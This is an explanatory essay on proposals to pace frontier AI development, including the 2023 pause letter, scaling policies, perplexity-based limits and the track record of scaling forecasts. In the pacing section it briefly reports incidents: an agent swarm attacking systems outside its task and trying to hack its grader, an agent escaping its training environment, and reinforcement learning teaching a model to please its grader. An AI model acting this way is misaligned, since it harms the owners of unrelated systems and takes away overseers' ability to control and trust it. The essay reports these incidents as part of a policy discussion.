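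On 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories wanted every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose it if the companies refused. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that outside auditors could check. The signatories quoted OpenAI's sentence about review and limits on compute, and replied that the time for those measures had already come.

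More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. The objections came from several directions:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt.
- Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on the stochastic parrots paper thought the letter dwelt on imagined future systems and neglected the harm that companies were already doing.
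- Altman thought it lacked technical detail about where to pause, and added that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5.
- Others expected a pause to create an overhang or to help China catch up.

Altman's complaint was fair. The letter didn't define "more powerful", so a laboratory couldn't tell whether the limit applied to compute, test scores or something else. It also gave no test for deciding when training could safely resume.

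No major laboratory announced a pause. In May, Google disclosed that it was training Gemini, whose largest version probably used more compute than GPT-4. Musk had founded his own AI company, xAI, in the month he signed. That October, President Biden adopted one of OpenAI's milder suggestions by ordering developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any known run had exceeded that size.

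Later events suggest that limiting compute alone would have achieved less than the letter's signatories hoped. Compute grew slowly after GPT-4, yet models became much more capable through post-training. The period is still poor evidence that a pause would have been useless, because the letter's main purpose was to give people time to write and enforce safety rules, and nobody tried that.

### Promises to stop if tests fail

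Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 19 September 2023. Under such a policy, a laboratory keeps scaling until its tests find a dangerous ability, then stops unless it has suitable safeguards. The policy therefore specifies what would trigger a pause and what would end it, which the open letter calling for a six-month pause did not.

Anthropic ranked models by safety level, an idea borrowed from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put its model, Claude, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines, or if it could act on its own to a limited degree. The company promised to test for these abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and to pause training if it couldn't meet the next level's safety requirements. If compute grows 4.1-fold a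 year and efficiency 2.8-fold, effective compute quadruples in about seven months.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* followed in December 2023. The company would score models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, on a scale from low to critical. It would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower.

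These promises had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic added its level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. But the companies wrote the rules, ran most of the tests and could change either. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to stop training unilaterally, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone while competitors continued. The policies had spread, as Amodei's race to the top predicts, but each company made its caution depend on its rivals, so the policies then weakened in line with the race model.

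### From pausing to pacing

In June 2026 Amodei asked the US government to require tests of frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. He also wanted tests of automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that by September OpenAI was also calling for someone to slow the race. Amodei published his own proposal a few days later.

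Besides recursive self-improvement, Amodei cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. The damage was small, but he worries that a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He adds that Anthropic and other companies have had similar but less severe incidents.

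His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check training as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

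Anthropic committed to the first step and has begun working with such evaluators. In November Amodei also outlined legislation that includes audits and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. On the same day he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

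These sacrifices are real but small. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it grows by only about 17% in six weeks. Amodei believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and no company will give up that much time alone. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. However, he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

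Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in rules that preserve the current ranking, and Amodei promises that developers need not lose their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing. Amodei could still be right despite this interest, so Karpf's objection is mostly about who should write and enforce the limits. Amodei has asked for legislation, which partly answers the objection.

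OpenAI has also changed its position since 2023, when it thought that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its closed training environment. It described the competitive disadvantage as real and argued that shared rules would keep careful laboratories from falling behind.

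Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI has proposed limits but hasn't named the first one, the body that would check compliance, or the penalty for exceeding a limit.

### Perplexity as the yardstick

Developers need a shared measure to set a shared limit, and the open letter of 2023 didn't have one. Pachocki proposed perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a limit on one also limits the other. He expects further transformative abilities when the loss on OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be. Developers would agree not to pass a limit based on perplexity and other measurements until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring models, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

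Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a basis for limits. A better algorithm lets a developer build a stronger model without using more compute, but the improvement still lowers the model's loss, and therefore its perplexity. Mowshowitz quotes a member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, who prefers perplexity for this reason.

Comparing companies is harder. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 910. The first divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, for a loss of 0.70 per token, and the second divides it into 1,700, for a loss of 0.54. The second model would seem far past a limit of 0.68 although it is no better. Developers can correct this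 by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, and OpenAI employees quickly replied that such an adjustment was easy.

Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December, four days after Mowshowitz had called on the company to do so. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it as the basis for a limit. He argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, that developers could manipulate it, and that a limit on pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning. That shift could be harmful, since the experiments with o3 suggest that long reinforcement learning runs can teach a model to please its grader.

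Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those whose base models had the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading laboratories, the limit would at most lengthen the time needed for a year of progress to about 23 months. Ivanov expects that the slowdown under an actual limit would probably be smaller, because developers would move money and staff to post-training.

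In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the laboratories' safety plans, objected that a developer could deliberately raise a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities it cared about. For example, it could leave out text that helps only with predicting old forum posts. He would also limit AI research, because better algorithms would otherwise accumulate while the limit was in place and make a sudden jump possible. This is the overhang argument, made here by someone who wants to slow AI down. He prefers limits on compute or compulsory delays before deployment.

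Manheim conceded that perplexity is probably harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but he thinks limits on pretraining alone can't be enough. He would rather stop all training until there are agreed rules. More importantly for any pause, Stein-Perlman conceded that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. A pause today therefore raises the question of what would have to happen before it could end, much as Amodei asked what developers would have done with extra time in 2023.

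Anthropic has proposed monitoring the development process as well as its products. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. These measures are more directly relevant to recursive self-improvement than perplexity is. Only the laboratory has the information they depend on, so they can support a limit only if independent evaluators can check them.

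## How forecasts based on scaling have fared

Anyone who sets a limit on AI progress needs a forecast, because the limit has to be in place before a dangerous model is built. A laboratory also needs one to decide how large a computer to order. A forecaster who trusts scaling first extends the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms), then estimates what a model trained with that much could do. Since 2020, forecasters have been fairly accurate about computing power. They have been less accurate about what models can do with it, and most of them expected too little.

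Forecasters can fit a formula to predict scores on a single test. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that if every model has the same number of training tokens per parameter, the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests follows a power law in training compute. Like OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's programming scores, this works only where small models already succeed sometimes, so forecasters can't use it to predict when AI will transform the economy.

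### Dating powerful AI from the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, turned to biology for that second step. In a draft report, she estimated when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's.

1. Estimate how much a human brain computes. Cotra used a central figure of 10^15 FLOP per second and assumed that a comparable AI model would need about ten times as much to run.
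2. Estimate the compute needed to train such a model with the methods of 2020. Six comparisons, or "biological anchors", give very different answers, so each gets a weight.
3. Assume that better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years.
4. Assume that the price of computing halves every two and a half years.
5. Assume that the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and that spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of US economic output.
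6. For each year, add up the probability of all the requirements that the largest affordable run would meet.

| Anchor | What it takes as the training requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes while a person grows up, adjusted upward | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
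| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Everything that nervous systems computed while humans evolved | 10% |

The last 10% covered the possibility that none of these would be enough. The anchors differ by many orders of magnitude. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP, while the evolution anchor is around 10^41. The median date was about 2050.

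The hardware forecast has held up well. A dollar bought roughly 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and was forecast to buy four times as much by 2025, enough for a $1 billion training run to use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025, used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost around $500 million.

The assumption about algorithms matters more for the date. Suppose the requirement with 2020 methods is 10^34 FLOP, near the middle of the range. If better algorithms halve it every two and a half years, the largest training run of 2025 has an effective compute of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. Effective compute then grows about 2.5-fold a year and reaches the requirement in 2042. With the 2.8-fold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, effective compute starts at 6.9 × 10^28 FLOP, grows 5.2-fold a year and reaches the requirement in 2032, ten years earlier. It is still unclear which assumption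 is right, since Byrnes's estimate of 30% a year for learning algorithms alone would make Cotra's halving time almost exactly correct.

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the anchors themselves. He argued that an AI system will not work like a brain or like evolution, so the amount of computation either performs is very weak evidence of how much the AI system needs. He pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010. The objection is strong against any one anchor but weaker against the whole model, because a distribution spread over so many orders of magnitude doesn't depend much on any one anchor. However, a distribution that wide is of little use for planning.

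In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. Her main reasons, which had little to do with hardware prices, were that she was now forecasting a less demanding milestone, AI that could do most of the work of research, and that she thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough. In a discussion in late 2023 she gave a median of 13 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. That put the date earlier again, at about 2036, though for a different milestone.

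### The contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks by June 2022 and later dates. The table gives their central forecasts for June 2022 and the results, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems for secondary-school students | 13 | 50 |
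| MMLU exam questions | 57 | 68 |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73 | 75 |
| Classifying images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70 | 67 |

Two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. On MATH they had not expected a score of 50% until 2025.

Their forecast for the MATH benchmark had looked bold. The best score in 2021 was about 7%, and the benchmark's creators had calculated that, on the existing trend, a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. Google's Minerva reached 50% with 540 billion parameters. Google built it by training PaLM further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Minerva wrote out its steps, and Google had it answer each question many times and used the most common answer. With a single attempt per question, it scored 34%. The earlier trend was based on one method of training and testing models, and Google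 changed several parts of that method within a year.

On MMLU, a cleaner case, DeepMind's Gopher scored 60%, close to the forecast of 57%. Chinchilla then scored almost eight points higher with no more training compute, mainly because it divided that compute better between parameters and text. Even a forecaster who knew 2022's computing budgets exactly would have missed this gain.

The forecasters overestimated progress on altered images, and their video forecast was nearly right. They underestimated progress on the two tests given to language models, which is also where money and researchers were going.

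### How later forecasts have done

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of newer forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, expected far too little progress, as did the public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Allowing six to 18 months for what they promised within six would have been a good forecast.

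Todd, a writer on AI and careers, acknowledges errors in his own forecasts. In March 2025 he predicted that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028, and so far they have: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation while a model answers, and software that lets models act as agents. But he also forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July.

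These misses are not independent, because all the forecasts cover the same 18 months. A single burst of progress would make nearly all of them look too pessimistic. Todd's ranking of the groups could change if AI progress slowed over the next 18 months.

Cotra also came to think her forecasts were too low, after a much shorter time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the model succeeds half the time. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later, with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) wrote that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very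 rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the longest horizon might have hardly moved. METR had few tasks that long, and models were close to solving most of the ones it had.

Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that by the end of 2025 measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With data up to July 2026, they put it at about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff they had placed in 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The earlier figure rises from 65% to 75% if each prediction is averaged separately instead of grouped by type.

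A more basic objection is that these forecasts predict the wrong thing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For *AI 2027*, the ratios were above 110. Test tasks are self-contained and have clear ways to check the answer, while real research is messier, so a forecast that is right about the benchmark can still be badly wrong about real work. However, customers were paying these companies more than most forecasters had expected, which suggests that the gains were not limited to tests.

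### The slowdown debate

While most forecasters were underestimating AI as a whole, many people in the field concluded that pretraining had stopped working. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg and Reuters reported similar problems at other laboratories. Ilya Sutskever, one of the earliest believers in scaling, who had left OpenAI to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling pretraining had levelled off. Sam Altman replied that there was no wall.

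OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and many users were disappointed. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller Claude model from the previous autumn, and that this was "a big disaster" for the company.

GPT-4.5 did better on a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining scores from many benchmarks into a single number. It scored 137.6, against 134.3 for that Claude model. The trend line through the best models without step-by-step reasoning, from GPT-4 onward, stood at 135.6 on the day GPT-4.5 came out, so the model was slightly ahead of the trend for its kind. It looked weak because OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier, had scored 142.7.

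On the same index, the best models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year, while the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. In an earlier report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI found a speed-up around that time in three of four measures. The exception was a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not been training for. Several things changed within a few months, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so the data can't show how much each contributed to the speed-up.

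In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, the blogger who wrote the sceptical 2021 post on larger language models points out that the index for OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Some people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with research. The simpler explanation is that both laboratories got the same boost from large-scale reasoning training, and Anthropic got it later. This accounts for both speed-ups with a single cause, though the data on any one company are sparse.

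Sutskever made the best-known statement of the sceptical view in November 2025. He called the years from 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling, and said that AI was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He said that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but doubted that it would transform everything.

Others thought the pause was temporary. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining wasn't dead and was only on hold while developers made cheaper gains from reasoning. Outsiders couldn't check this because no leading laboratory published its models' losses.

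### What OpenAI's losses show

OpenAI did so a year later, when Pachocki released the losses of 13 base models, all measured on the same collection of the company's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and less than 0.8 for the latest models. The first model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76.

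These three losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

Losses changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then dropped. Cotra and Denain estimated a sevenfold speed-up by fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, but takes just under one at the later rate of 0.156. The factor of seven depends on the fit, and METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

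A scaling law predicts the opposite shape. Suppose the loss L is a floor E plus a power law in effective compute with exponent k, and effective compute grows at a steady exponential rate r. The yearly fall is then

$$-\frac{dL}{dt}=k\,r\,(L-E)$$

As L approaches the floor, it falls by less each year. For the curve to become seven times steeper with the same exponent, r has to rise more than sevenfold. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been doubling every year, it would have had to start growing more than 128-fold a year. No company can sustain that growth, so an unusually slow period was probably followed by an unusually fast one.

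GPT-4.5 explains much of the slow period. Mowshowitz notes that its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, released 14 months later, so OpenAI had already trained a much better predictor in early 2025. OpenAI then returned to smaller runs for GPT-5. The larger run had lowered the loss, as expected under premise 1, and the curve stayed flat afterwards because OpenAI used its computing power for other things.

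### Better models without lower loss

The pairs of models with similar losses are a good test of whether pretraining alone determined the models' performance. The table lists OpenAI's losses beside Epoch's index.

| Earlier model | Later model with a similar loss | Gain on the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023): 126.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025): 153.3 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025): 137.6 | GPT-5.5 (April 2026): 158.7 | 21.0 |

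For comparison, GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points more than GPT-4, and that gain includes two years of better post-training as well as a lower loss. The higher scores in the table did not come from better next-token prediction on OpenAI's code. Anyone who claimed in 2023 that larger pretraining runs were the only important source of progress was wrong. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic also produced big gains on the index with almost no change in loss.

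Pretraining still mattered. Reinforcement learning builds on what a base model can already sometimes do, so GPT-5.2 needed a base model of about GPT-4's quality. Nobody has shown that the same training would have done as much for GPT-3.

For open models, Ivanov's estimate that about half of the progress continues at a fixed perplexity comes from 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov computed the loss of each model's base version on text from after its training data ended, adjusted for differences in how the models split text into tokens, and fitted a straight-line formula:

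$$\text{index}=a+b\times\text{loss}+c\times\text{release date}$$

The coefficient c, the yearly gain for models whose base versions predict text equally well, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year.

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI gained nearly 10 points a year at almost the same loss. That is more than Ivanov's figure, probably because it includes the switch to reasoning, which a developer can make only once. Ivanov's models were all reasoning models already. Open models also differ from closed ones because their developers can train on the outputs of stronger models, which may improve a model's answers more than its predictions. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading laboratories.

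### How solid the record is

If the measurements are right, the fall in 2026 is evidence against the claim that pretraining was exhausted. However, there are several reasons to doubt the measurements.

One is a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. It used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and another from GPT-4o on, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If it produced 5% fewer tokens from OpenAI's code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, and a later model with a loss of 0.91 would be better than GPT-4. An uncorrected change could therefore have hidden some progress between 2023 and 2025, but it would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

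The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, partly because the test set is small, as OpenAI admits. Its size matters less than it seems to, because every model was tested on the same code, so an easy passage lowers all their losses together. Ord's other complaint is more serious. Developers now train models on much more code, so a test made of code may exaggerate how much better the models have become at predicting text in general. Ivanov's data weaken this objection, because the open models' losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text rose and fell together, and Ivanov's estimate hardly depended on which kind of text was used. However, data from open models can't show what OpenAI did with its own training data.

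The record also plots loss against date. Raschka, who had insisted throughout that pretraining was not plateauing, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, but OpenAI has not published the compute figures. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new models follow the old scaling curve with far more compute or follow a better curve.

The remaining explanation is the backlog that gw suggested. As evidence, gw cites Greg Brockman, who described a model finished around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. The date matches the bend in METR's chart. The next big improvement came five or six months later, which was enough time for another large run of three or four months. If gw is right, the rate was unusually low before the bend and has been unusually high since, and a forecaster who extended the steep line into 2027 would be relying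 on a backlog that OpenAI can use only once. Anthropic's losses fit this account. Techkoll reports that they also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because they had kept falling before then.

Pachocki expects more to come, and thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. If that happens, Sutskever will have been right that progress would depend on research again, but he may have underestimated how much of that research would go into pretraining.

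### A faster fall without a faster rise

Test scores have not yet reflected the sevenfold faster fall in loss, although they should have if lower loss brings new abilities. OpenAI's score on Epoch's index rose by 7.8 points between GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. That is 13.5 points a year, about the same as the trend since the first reasoning models. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers confirmed that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own has a break in trend that matches the one in the losses.

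METR suggests that a model's score depends on how well its base model predicts text and how well it uses the tokens it writes while working on an answer. Reasoning training improved the use of tokens from 2024 on, when prediction was barely improving. In 2026 the balance may have shifted, with prediction improving faster and the use of tokens more slowly. Together these changes could produce a steady trend, although it would take some luck for them to offset each other so closely. METR presents this only as a possible explanation, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

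An index built from benchmarks could also miss a real acceleration. A point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of improvement, and once models solve nearly all of a test's questions, a much better model can score only slightly higher. The first groundbreaking results in mathematics came from a model with one of the lowest losses on record, and few tests in such an index could have detected them.
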